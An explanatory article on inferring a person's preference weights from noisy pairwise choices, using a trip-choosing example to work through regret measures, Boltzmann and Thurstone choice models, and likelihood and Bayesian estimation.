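# Learning a person's preferences from noisy pairwise choices when the person is boundedly rational

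## What is being learned, from what, and how is success measured?

Preference learning from pairwise choices means working out what a person values by showing them options two at a time and recording which ones they pick. The person never states their values as numbers, so the system has to infer them from the picks alone. Some picks are mistakes, because people have limited attention, time and patience for calculation. Someone who prefers the quieter hotel will sometimes click on the other one. Economists call people boundedly rational when they choose by their own preferences but do so imperfectly. Psychologists have worked on versions of this inference problem since the 1920s, and much the same mathematics is now used to train chatbots on human feedback.

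In the interactive version, the system shows two options, the person picks one, and the system revises its estimate of what the person wants. It then uses that estimate to help choose the next two options. Each choice between two options is a comparison, also known as a duel. Because the system chooses the questions, it partly determines what it can learn. If it only offers beach holidays, it will learn nothing about how the person feels about mountains.

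Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, give a current instance. Their chatbot tutor can answer in six styles, among them a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a concise cheat-sheet. Each time a student asks a question, the system displays answers in two of the styles and the student picks one. After 24 questions the student leaves and another arrives with different tastes. (The students in this benchmark were language models playing a role, so it tests the loop and not human behaviour.)

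### Features, weights and utility

The system describes each option by a feature vector x, a list of numbers, so that what it learns from one comparison can apply to others. The preference vector θ holds the weight the person puts on each feature, and an option's utility is the weighted sum θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … The system has the features of every option but cannot observe θ.

Take an assistant that proposes trips. It describes each trip by two features, comfort and cheapness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The traveller's preference vector is θ = (0.8, 0.6), so comfort counts for a third more than cheapness. Three trips are on offer:

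| Trip | Comfort | Cheapness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day train | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Sleeper train | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Coach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

Suppose the assistant shows the sleeper and the coach. The feature difference is z = (0.9 − 0.2, 0.3 − 0.9) = (0.7, −0.6), and the utility gap is θ·z = 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.20 in favour of the sleeper. The traveller will probably pick the sleeper, and is more likely to do so when the gap is larger or the traveller is more rational.

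If the traveller chooses the sleeper, the assistant has some evidence that 0.7θ₁ > 0.6θ₂, meaning that the weight on comfort is more than six sevenths of the weight on cheapness. If the traveller never erred, this one answer would rule out every θ that violates the inequality, but because real travellers do err, it only makes those values less likely. Any feature on which the two trips are equal drops out of z, so a choice between two trips at the same price reveals nothing about how much the traveller minds paying.

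The example is similar to tasks that researchers use, but simpler. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) introduced *FlightPref*, a game in which an assistant learns a user's preferences over flights with eight features, though it learns them from the user's verbal descriptions. The flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) has four features (departure time, duration, stops and price), five rounds, and three flights per round instead of the example's two.

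People can violate the assumption of linear utility. A traveller, for example, might care about comfort only up to the point where sleep becomes possible. But the assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because the designer chooses the features. Puech and colleagues wanted to allow for students who like proofs for one question and numbered steps for another. They used six features to mark which style an answer has and a seventh to score how well that style suits the question. A fixed θ over these seven features can favour different styles on different questions.

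### Why ask for comparisons and not scores?

Someone who rates the sleeper 90 and the coach 70 tells us which they prefer and by how much, whereas a comparison gives only one bit, which they prefer. Sorting scores always produces an order, so it seems that comparisons could never do better than scores.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that reasoning with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numerical answers into orderings and counted the errors in both sets of answers. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers, and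 for areas of circles it was 6% and 18%. People evidently do not compare items by scoring each one and subtracting.

The margin was much smaller in the two tasks closest to preference, where no true answer exists and "error" meant disagreement between people: 29% against 31% for rating advertising taglines, and 22% against 27% for judging the relevance of search results. The case for comparisons in matters of taste therefore rests less on these error rates than on speed and calibration. People finished the comparison version sooner in every task. Scores need calibration because one person's 7 is another's 9, and the same person's scale may drift over an afternoon. Shah and colleagues also proved that estimation error falls at the same rate under either format as the number of answers grows, so comparisons are more accurate only where their noise is low enough. They advise measuring the noise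 on a few questions with known answers before choosing a format.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later findings also favour comparisons, with only one published exception. It proposes collecting both ratings and comparisons. Ratings are quick to give but cluster at the top of the scale, where a recommender most needs to tell good items from the best. Comparisons can separate those items but require the person to consider two at once. In the paper's simulations, splitting a fixed budget between the two formats beat using either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the system focused its comparisons on those items.

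A more basic objection is that a pick does not record how much better the chosen option was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two chatbots, one of which corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt while the other has slightly nicer prose on two. The second wins more comparisons. They prove that no training method that uses only such picks can always find the model its developer would prefer, and they propose asking people what they would pay for each improvement, which took their labellers roughly 6 to 10% longer per item. The proof depends on every comparison staying within one prompt, so that nobody weighs the medical fix against the prose. The trip assistant, by contrast, can ask the person to choose between any two trips, and with linear utility a series of such choices determines how much cheaper a trip must be to make up for a given loss of comfort.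 The objection still applies to systems that can't pose the trade-off directly.

### A short history

The idea that inconsistent answers can serve as measurements goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that a person judging the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions will not always give the same verdict. He supposed that each look produces a momentary impression of quality, that these impressions vary around a typical value in a bell curve, and that the person picks the specimen that makes the better impression. The distance between the specimens can then be calculated from how often each one wins. In his simplest case, a specimen that wins 84% of the time lies about 1.4 standard deviations above its rival. If the person always gave the same verdict, the answers would reveal the order of the specimens but not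 the distances between them. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that replaced the bell curve with a logistic curve, which is easier to compute with. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same form from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer.

In all of this work, someone else chose the pairs. When the learner chooses them, the problem is called a dueling bandit problem, a name from Yue and Joachims (2009), *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees a numerical payoff each time. Yue and Joachims were working on search engines, whose users don't supply such a number. But a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and tell from the clicks which method the user prefers. Busa-Fekete,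 Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) surveyed the field in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, gave guarantees for the version with feature vectors and a hidden θ. Pairwise choices are also used to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs, a Bradley–Terry fit turns their picks into a learned utility function, and further training pushes the model towards outputs that score well on it. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the language model on the picks without a separate utility function.

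### Regret, and what it leaves out

The usual measure of success is regret: the utility lost by showing the chosen options instead of the best available one. If x* is the best option and the system shows x₁ and x₂, the regret of that round is

θ·x* − ½(θ·x₁ + θ·x₂),

and the total is the sum over all rounds. This is the definition that Saha and Gopalan use. In the round above the best trip was the day train, at 0.98, and the two trips on show averaged 0.80, so the regret is 0.18. Weak regret counts only the better of the two, θ·x* − max(θ·x₁, θ·x₂), which here is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. It can never exceed the average version, as Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, point out.

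Which regret measure fits depends on how the worse option affects the person. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) recommends weak regret when the worse option does no real harm to the pair. A search user who must read both sets of results suffers from the bad one. For a traveller who books only one trip, a poor alternative on the screen seems to matter only if they book it, which a boundedly rational traveller sometimes does. If the traveller picks the sleeper with probability p, the expected loss is 0.08 + (1 − p) × 0.20. This is 0.08, the weak regret, for someone who never errs and 0.18, the average regret, for someone who picks by coin flip, with real travellers in between.

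The choice of regret also affects how freely a system can experiment. Under weak regret, it can keep the best trip found so far in one slot and try anything in the other. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret*, use this to keep total weak regret constant however long the interaction lasts. Under average regret, every experiment adds regret, which stops accumulating only when both slots hold the best option. Yue and Joachims let their system show the best option twice, which adds no regret but yields no information. Puech and colleagues require two different options each time, so even a system given the true θ would keep incurring regret from the runner-up. In the trip example, showing the day train next to the sleeper adds 0.04 per round. Puech and colleagues therefore score systems on the regret above this minimum.

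Papers use the term "strong regret" for different quantities, so their figures may not be comparable. Puech and colleagues use it for the sum of the two losses rather than their average, which doubles 0.18 to 0.36. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, uses it for the loss from the worse option alone. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced the terms strong and weak regret, and based both on the probability that the best option would beat the one shown, minus one half, rather than on utility. Saha and Gopalan prove that this measure and the utility version stay within constant factors of each other in their setting, where utilities are bounded and the noise level is fixed. For a very rational person, the two measures can diverge. Such a traveller would choose the day train over either the sleeper or the coach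 almost every time, so both look about equally bad on the probability scale, although one loses 0.08 in utility and the other 0.28. Utility is therefore the better measure when the person's rationality is itself in question.

Low regret does not require an accurate estimate of θ. Suppose the assistant estimates θ̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which swaps the two weights. This estimate is a Euclidean distance of 0.28 from θ and wrongly ranks the coach above the sleeper. But it still ranks the day train first, at 0.98, so the traveller loses nothing. If the day train sells out, the assistant will recommend the coach, and the traveller will lose 0.20.

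Conversely, an accurate θ̂ leads to good recommendations from any catalogue, including trips nobody has proposed yet. If x̂ is the option that looks best under θ̂, then θ̂·(x* − x̂) cannot be positive. The loss θ·(x* − x̂) is therefore at most (θ − θ̂)·(x* − x̂), which is at most the error in θ̂ times the distance between x* and x̂.

Success can also be measured by the quality of one final recommendation, ignoring everything shown before it. This suits a system that questions the person for a while and then commits to an answer. Puech and colleagues cite an earlier system of this kind, UserAlign, which was evaluated on how often its final response wins and how many questions it needed. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) combines the two aims by first identifying the best option and then pairing it with itself to keep strong regret low. Under the final-recommendation measure, the sleeper-or-coach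 question carried no penalty and was fairly good, since it sets comfort directly against price. Its average regret was 0.18, more than four times that of showing the day train beside the sleeper.

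## How can a boundedly rational chooser be modelled?

To learn from the sleeper-or-coach question, the assistant needs a model of how often a traveller with a given θ would pick each trip. Without one, it can't judge whether a click on the coach is a slip or a sign that its estimate of the weights is wrong.

The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model. A person with preference vector θ and rationality parameter β picks the first option with probability

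P(first) = σ(β θ·z) = 1/(1 + e^(−β θ·z)),

where z is the feature difference and θ·z the utility gap. The odds in favour of the better option are e^(β × gap). For the three trips, the traveller picks the better one with these probabilities:

| β | Day train or sleeper (gap 0.08) | Sleeper or coach (gap 0.20) | Day train or coach (gap 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
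| 5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Only the product of β and θ enters the formula. A traveller with β = 5 and θ = (0.8, 0.6) therefore has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 1 and θ = (4, 3), so β can be interpreted only once the scale of utility is fixed. Here we fix the scale by giving θ length 1. Many papers instead set β = 1 and let the length of θ represent how consistent the person is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that separating β from the length of θ requires some calibration choices between options whose utilities are already known. A later section covers how to estimate β.

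### Two derivations

The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, held that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann model from this idea by supposing that the person's average utility falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice can produce the same shortfall. For example, a traveller offered all three trips could lose 0.064 on average by taking the day train 77% of the time, the coach 23%, and the sleeper never. But knowing the shortfall is no reason to assume that the traveller avoids the sleeper. Jeon, Milli and Dragan therefore choose the pattern with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, because it adds the least information beyond ε. That pattern is the Boltzmann model.

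Maximising the entropy subject to a fixed average utility means setting the derivative of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + β Σ pᵢuᵢ − λ Σ pᵢ to zero. This gives log pᵢ = βuᵢ + constant, so each option's probability is proportional to e^(βuᵢ). For ε = 0.064, β = 5, and the traveller takes the day train 52% of the time, the sleeper 35% and the coach 13%. A smaller ε means a larger β, and β goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

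With only two options, the shortfall alone fixes the error probability at ε divided by the gap, so entropy plays no part in determining it. The same ε also cannot apply to every pair. At β = 5 the traveller loses 0.054 on average when choosing between the sleeper and the coach. To lose that much when choosing between the day train and the sleeper, they would have to pick the worse trip two times out of three. The derivation yields a single β for all pairs only if ε is the average loss over the whole series of questions. That seems a fair reading of satisficing, but it is an extra assumption.

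The other derivation starts, as Thurstone did, from perceptions of utility that carry a fresh random error at each look. Economists call this a random utility model. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. Write the perceived utilities as u₁ + g₁/β and u₂ + g₂/β, where g falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)), and let Δ = u₁ − u₂. The person picks the first option when g₂ < g₁ + βΔ. For a given g₁ this has probability exp(−s e^(−βΔ)), with s = e^(−g₁). Since s has density e^(−s), averaging over it gives

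∫₀^∞ e^(−s) · e^(−s e^(−βΔ)) ds = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

which is the Boltzmann formula again. The two derivations disagree about where the randomness lies. In the entropy argument the probabilities express an observer's ignorance, while in random utility they describe real fluctuations in the person's judgement. Choices alone cannot settle which is right, because the formula is the same.

### Other shapes of error

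In Thurstone's model the errors are normal instead of Gumbel. If each perceived utility has standard deviation s, the person picks the first option with probability Φ(Δ/(√2 s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) interprets s as a limit of discernibility, since the choice is close to a coin flip when the utility gap is much smaller than s and nearly certain when it is much larger. A cruder alternative is a constant error rate, in which the person picks the worse option with the same probability whatever the gap.

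To see where the three part, set each of them to a 27% error rate on the sleeper and the coach, and then vary the gap:

| Utility gap | Boltzmann error | Thurstone error | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.20 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.28 | 20% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 27% |
| 1.00 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 27% |

Over the range of the three trips, it would take thousands of answers to distinguish the Boltzmann model from Thurstone's. They differ more at large gaps, which matters when the person makes a surprising choice. Suppose the traveller picks an option that is worse by 1.00 according to the current estimate of θ. Under Thurstone's model, that choice favours an estimate with the gap reversed over the current one by nearly 1,000 to 1. The ratio is 148 to 1 under the Boltzmann model and only 2.7 to 1 under a constant error rate. If the click was accidental,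 it would therefore distort the estimate most under Thurstone's model.

The constant rate handles slips well but is implausible for close calls, since it makes the traveller as reliable on a gap of 0.001 as on a gap of 1. It also discards the strength of preference. From a 73% preference for the sleeper, a Boltzmann learner can infer that β times the gap is 1, whereas a constant-error learner can infer only which trip is better. A common compromise, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, assumes the person follows the Boltzmann model 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. The error rate then never falls below 5%, and the surprising click has a likelihood ratio of about 17 to 1.

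### What the model rules out

All of these models constrain how a person's answers to different questions fit together. Suppose someone picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also pick x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they pick x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Linear stochastic transitivity is stricter still and requires every choice probability to be an increasing function of the difference in utility between the options. The Boltzmann and Thurstone models satisfy the linear version. A constant error rate satisfies the strong version but not the linear one, because widening the utility gap does not raise the probability of choosing the better option.

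The Boltzmann model also makes the sharper prediction that odds multiply along a chain of options. An experimenter can check this without knowing θ or β. If a traveller favours the day train over the sleeper at 1.5 to 1 and the sleeper over the coach at 2.7 to 1, the model predicts that they favour the day train over the coach at about 4 to 1.

A person can give circular answers under the Boltzmann model. Asked each of the three questions once, a traveller with β = 5 does so 17% of the time, with either direction equally likely. But the model excludes a person who reliably goes round in one direction. Someone who ignores small price differences and buys on comfort may prefer each slightly more expensive trip to the one before, yet prefer the cheapest to the most expensive because that difference is too big to ignore. If each of those preferences holds 80% of the time, the best-fitting Boltzmann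 model gives all three trips equal utility and predicts a 50% chance of either answer to each question, as if the person were indifferent.

The model also fails, more commonly, when the options are similar. If the traveller can take the day train at its usual fare, with cheapness 0.70, or the identical train at a slightly lower fare, with cheapness 0.72, the gap is 0.012. At β = 5, the model predicts that they choose the cheaper ticket 51.5% of the time, but almost everyone would choose it every time. The model is wrong because it treats the errors on the two options as independent, when any misjudgement of the train's comfort applies equally to both and cancels out. An assistant that asks such questions and trusts the model will greatly overestimate how much the traveller cares about price.

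With more than two options, similar options cause a further problem, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised against Luce's axiom in 1960. If a second coach company offers an identical service, the model keeps the odds between the day train and the first coach at 4 to 1. The train's share therefore falls from 80% to 67%, although the second coach should take customers mostly from the first.

Some apparent errors may occur because the person cannot compare the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom. A person may regard neither as better without regarding them as equal. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between incomparable options will look boundedly rational to the learner, since they may choose differently on different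 occasions. The fitted model would represent this inconsistency as a small utility gap or a low β. Letting the person answer "I can't say" would separate these cases from ordinary choices, but people would also give that answer when two options are too close to distinguish.

### Does the chooser have to know the utilities exactly?

The Boltzmann probabilities depend on the exact utilities, so a person seemingly has to know those utilities perfectly to produce them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. One of their examples is a film viewer who is still finding out that they like thrillers. In their version of the model, the person applies the Boltzmann formula to their current utility estimates, which approach the true utilities over time.

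*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises one approach, from work by Ortega and Braun. The chooser starts out indifferent between the options, and finding out which is better takes effort in proportion to how far the choice probabilities move from that starting point. The best trade-off between utility and effort gives the Boltzmann formula, where β reflects how much effort the chooser can make.

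A person can make this trade-off without calculating it. Suppose the traveller glances back and forth between the sleeper and the coach, favouring the sleeper at each glance with probability 0.55. They stop once they have favoured one trip k more times than the other, and take that trip. They choose the sleeper with probability 1/(1 + (0.45/0.55)^k), which is 0.73 for a lead of 5 and 0.99 for a lead of 25. These match the figures in the middle column of the first table, with the required lead k in place of β. In this model β measures the traveller's patience, and the traveller never knows either utility.

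The reply works only if the glances are right on average. A traveller who wrongly believes that sleepers are noisy will lean towards the coach at every glance, and will make this mistake more consistently if they take longer to decide. Choosers who are still learning, or who don't notice small differences between options, need separate models.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends a broader approach, resource rationality, which explains biases as the sensible use of limited computation. On this approach, a system should give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. In the glancing procedure, that is right if the person took longer because they demanded a bigger lead. If the lead is fixed, a slow answer is no more reliable than a quick one and is mainly a sign that the options are close.

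### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

Each trip is a finished outcome, but when people train robots, the options are usually short clips of behaviour. The usual model adds up the reward (the utility earned at each step) in each clip and applies the Boltzmann formula to the difference between the sums. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge something other than this sum. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car scraping a wall but escaping a crash. The first clip has the higher sum because it leaves out the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

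Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by regret, by which they mean how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. (This is a property of the clip, and not the system's loss from showing poor options.) Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still earn from situation s. When chance plays no part,

regret(clip) = V(start) − [reward within the clip + V(end)],

and the person picks clip 1 with probability σ(regret₂ − regret₁). Flawless behaviour has zero regret. The speeding car has high regret because V(end) is terrible.

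Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited choices over all pairs of clips, any reward function that perfectly fits regret-based choices leads to the same best behaviour as the person's own. This is because a clip has zero regret exactly when every move in it is the best available, so the clips that rank highest show which moves are best. Summed reward offers no such guarantee. Suppose a safe move gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either r or −10 with equal probability. For every positive r, a person who compares sums without error prefers winning the gamble to the safe move, and the safe move to losing. Their choices are therefore the same at r = 9, where the safe move is better on average, as at r = 11, where the gamble is.

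Boltzmann errors would solve that problem, since their frequency depends on the size of r. As Thurstone argued, how inconsistently a person chooses between two options shows how far apart the person values them. But Boltzmann errors can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it cancels when the person compares clips of equal length. Yet changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step turns a robot that hurries to its goal into one that avoids reaching it.

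To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues taught 143 Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game in which a van earns and loses money on a grid. They dropped 58 people who failed a comprehension test and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 made 1,812 choices. Because the researchers had set the payoffs themselves, they could check each choice model without inferring what people wanted. The average log loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for coin flips, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56% for the choice a person actually made. Regret predicted choices better than summed reward did, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Adding a constant rate of random answers improved neither model.

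A model with free weights on the starting value, the reward within the clip and the ending value did slightly better, at 0.548. Its weight on the starting value was only about half what regret requires, so people seem to allow less for a bad starting position than they would if they judged clips by regret.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that learning from regret requires the person's beliefs about the world to be correct. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, next to the treasure. They will prefer clips in which the robot moves left. A learner that assumes the person knows the map will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its reward plus the person's own estimate of what will follow,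 and learning both. They prove that, under their axioms, this separates what the person wants from what the person believes, though itequires estimating a second unknown function.

The interface also affects which model fits. In experiments with a similar game, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed some participants each clip's regret and others its summed reward. Each group's choices moved towards the statistic it saw, even though nobody had told participants to use it. Training people to calculate either statistic also moved their choices towards it. When the trained participants then moved to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect, possibly because regret is tiring to work out.

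The choice between regret and summed reward matters little for an assistant that proposes complete trips. Knox and colleagues point out that the two give the same predictions when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. The choice becomes important when people judge unfinished behaviour.

### Why use the Boltzmann model anyway?

Much of the Boltzmann model's appeal is practical. With β fixed, the negative log-probability of the answers is a convex function of θ, so a fitting procedure can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The model also extends beyond comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off as Boltzmann choices from different sets of options, which lets a system combine these kinds of feedback.

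There is also evidence that a Boltzmann model can be useful even when it misdescribes how a person errs. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that the model can approximate many known systematic biases when β is fitted, and that learning β improves the inferred rewards. Setting β too high did the most harm, because the system then reads too much into each error. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations, assuming the standard Boltzmann model greatly harmed inference when the person was irrational in some other way. For a short-sighted driver, allowing for short-sightedness helped even when the details were wrong. The two papers' results are compatible because the first fitted β to the person, while the second used a default Boltzmann model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) adds a useful check, which is whether the model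 can explain what people do when their rewards are known, since a model that fails this test can't recover unknown rewards.

Fitting β can make the assistant more cautious about every answer, but it can't correct a bias that favours particular features. Suppose the traveller tends to click on whichever trip is on the left. If the assistant shuffles the positions, the habit looks like extra noise, and a lower β accounts for most of it. If the assistant always puts the cheaper trip on the left, the habit looks like a taste for cheap trips and distorts the estimate of θ.

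## How is the preference vector estimated, and what does one answer reveal?

Suppose the assistant knows β. Every candidate θ then gives a definite probability to each answer, and the assistant can score a candidate by how probable it makes the answers so far. Let yᵢ be 1 if the traveller picks the first option in comparison i, and 0 otherwise. If the answers are independent given θ, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of the product is the log-likelihood:

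ℓ(θ) = Σ [yᵢ log σ(βθ·zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(βθ·zᵢ))].

The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ that maximizes this sum. Finding it is a logistic regression on feature differences, which standard statistics packages can solve.

### Fitting six answers

Add a fourth trip to the catalogue, a flight with comfort 0.8 and cheapness 0.1. Its utility is 0.70, the same as the coach's. Four trips make six pairs, and the traveller with θ = (0.8, 0.6) and β = 5 answers each one once:

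| Question | z | Pick | Probability under the true θ | Probability under the fitted θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day train or sleeper | (−0.2, 0.4) | Day train | 60% | 72% |
| Day train or coach | (0.5, −0.2) | Day train | 80% | 83% |
| Sleeper or coach | (0.7, −0.6) | Coach | 27% | 34% |
| Day train or flight | (−0.1, 0.6) | Day train | 80% | 92% |
| Sleeper or flight | (0.1, 0.2) | Sleeper | 73% | 81% |
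| Flight or coach | (0.6, −0.8) | Flight | 50% | 30% |

Three of these picks go in a circle (coach over sleeper, sleeper over flight, flight over coach), so no θ agrees with all six. The fit has to weigh them against each other. The gradient of the log-likelihood shows how it does so:

∇ℓ(θ) = β Σ (yᵢ − σ(βθ·zᵢ)) zᵢ.

Each answer pushes θ towards the features in which the chosen trip was stronger, and the push is larger the less probable that choice was under the current θ. Newton's method, which scales each step by the curvature, starts at (0, 0), moves to (0.81, 0.77) and then (1.00, 0.95), and converges to θ̂ = (1.02, 0.97).

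At that point the pushes cancel, which means the gradient equals zero. Saha and Gopalan compute their estimate from the same condition. When it holds, the features of the chosen trips add up to the totals the model predicts. The six chosen trips have a total comfort of 4.0 and a total cheapness of 3.4, and θ̂ is the only preference vector for which those are also the expected totals.

The negative log-likelihood is convex in θ. A pick with log-odds u in its favour contributes the term log(1 + e^(−u)), whose second derivative, σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), is always positive. Since u is linear in θ, each term is also convex in θ, and so is their sum. The minimum is unique as long as the feature differences span the feature space.

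How good is the fit? It ranks the day train first, the sleeper second and the coach third, which is right, although the traveller picked the coach over the sleeper. But it puts the weight on comfort only 5% above the weight on cheapness, when the true figure is 33%. It also makes the six answers just 1.2 times as probable as the true θ does, so they hardly distinguish the two. The length of θ̂ is 1.41 instead of 1, which makes the traveller look more consistent than they are. (A later section covers how length trades off against β.)

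### When no finite estimate exists

Because the traveller's picks were circular, the log-likelihood has a maximum. If the traveller had chosen the coach over the flight in the last question, θ = (1, 1.3) would agree with all six answers. Each doubling of θ would then make every answer more probable, so the log-likelihood would keep rising without reaching a maximum. Statisticians call such answers separated.

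For this traveller, the six questions produce separated answers about 35% of the time. With β = 25, this rises to 93%, because people who rarely err rarely contradict themselves. The method therefore fails to give a finite estimate most often for the most rational people, at least when there are few answers. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, note that choosing the questions well doesn't guarantee a finite estimate, since separation depends on the answers actually given. They derive how many answers to a given set of questions are enough for a finite estimate to exist with high probability.

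The usual remedies restrict θ to a bounded region or add a penalty on its length. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty λ|θ|², which guarantees exactly one solution for any set of answers. Li and Xu caution that if the answers are separated, the size of the estimate in the runaway direction mostly reflects the strength of the penalty, which the assistant sets.

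### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for every θ instead of a single best one. It starts from a prior p(θ), which describes what it believes before asking anything, and multiplies it by the same likelihood:

p(θ | answers) ∝ p(θ) × Π P(answerᵢ | θ).

It can do this one answer at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next question.

Suppose there are four candidates, each with a prior probability of 25%: the true θ (0.8, 0.6), the swapped weights (0.6, 0.8), comfort only (1, 0) and cheapness only (0, 1). The six answers have probability 0.0379 under the first, 0.0371 under the second, 0.0016 under the third and 0.0028 under the fourth. Dividing each by the total gives posterior probabilities of about 48%, 47%, 2% and 4%. The assistant can now be fairly sure that the traveller cares about both features, but it cannot tell which matters more. Maximum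 likelihood would select the true θ from these four without showing that the swapped weights were almost as likely.

The true θ keeps its 48% probability even though the person picked the coach and the sleeper scores higher under θ. *Preference Construction* (2025) says the Bayesian approach has the advantage that a preference model can contradict some of the answers and still keep part of the probability.

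With many features, the assistant can't list every candidate. The robotics paper *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts from a uniform prior and samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each θ in proportion to its probability. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a normal prior and the Laplace approximation, which finds the peak of the posterior and fits a bell curve to the curvature there. This is quick because finding the peak is again a convex problem. The peak is the penalised estimate from before, since a normal prior centred on zero with variance 1/(2λ) has the same effect as the penalty λ|θ|².

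The prior strongly affects the estimate when there are few answers. If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior after the same six answers peaks at (0.49, 0.50). This estimate is half the length of the maximum likelihood estimate, and its weight on cheapness is slightly larger than the other weight. As *Preference Construction* notes, the likelihood outweighs the prior as comparisons accumulate. How soon that happens depends on how much each answer reveals.

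### The information in one comparison

If the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, the answers exclude most alternatives to θ̂, and if it is nearly flat they exclude few. Curvature therefore measures information. Differentiating the gradient once more and changing the sign gives the contribution of a single comparison:

I(z) = β² σ′(βθ·z) z zᵀ.

This is the Fisher information matrix. It does not depend on the answer y, so for a given θ the assistant can calculate the information in a question before asking it.

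The matrix z zᵀ, with entries zⱼzₖ, determines which direction of θ the answer gives information about. For a direction v of length 1, the information about θ along v is β²σ′(βθ·z)(v·z)². This is zero for any v at right angles to z, so one comparison informs the assistant about only one direction. With σ′(βθ·z) held fixed, the information grows with the square of the feature difference. Swapping the two options turns z into −z and leaves the information unchanged, while comparing an option with itself gives no information, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) remarks.

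The factor σ′(βθ·z) equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. It measures how unpredictable the answer is, with a maximum of ¼ at p = ½. The last factor, β², reflects how strongly the person's choices respond to utility. If β is small, even a large change in θ barely changes the choice probabilities.

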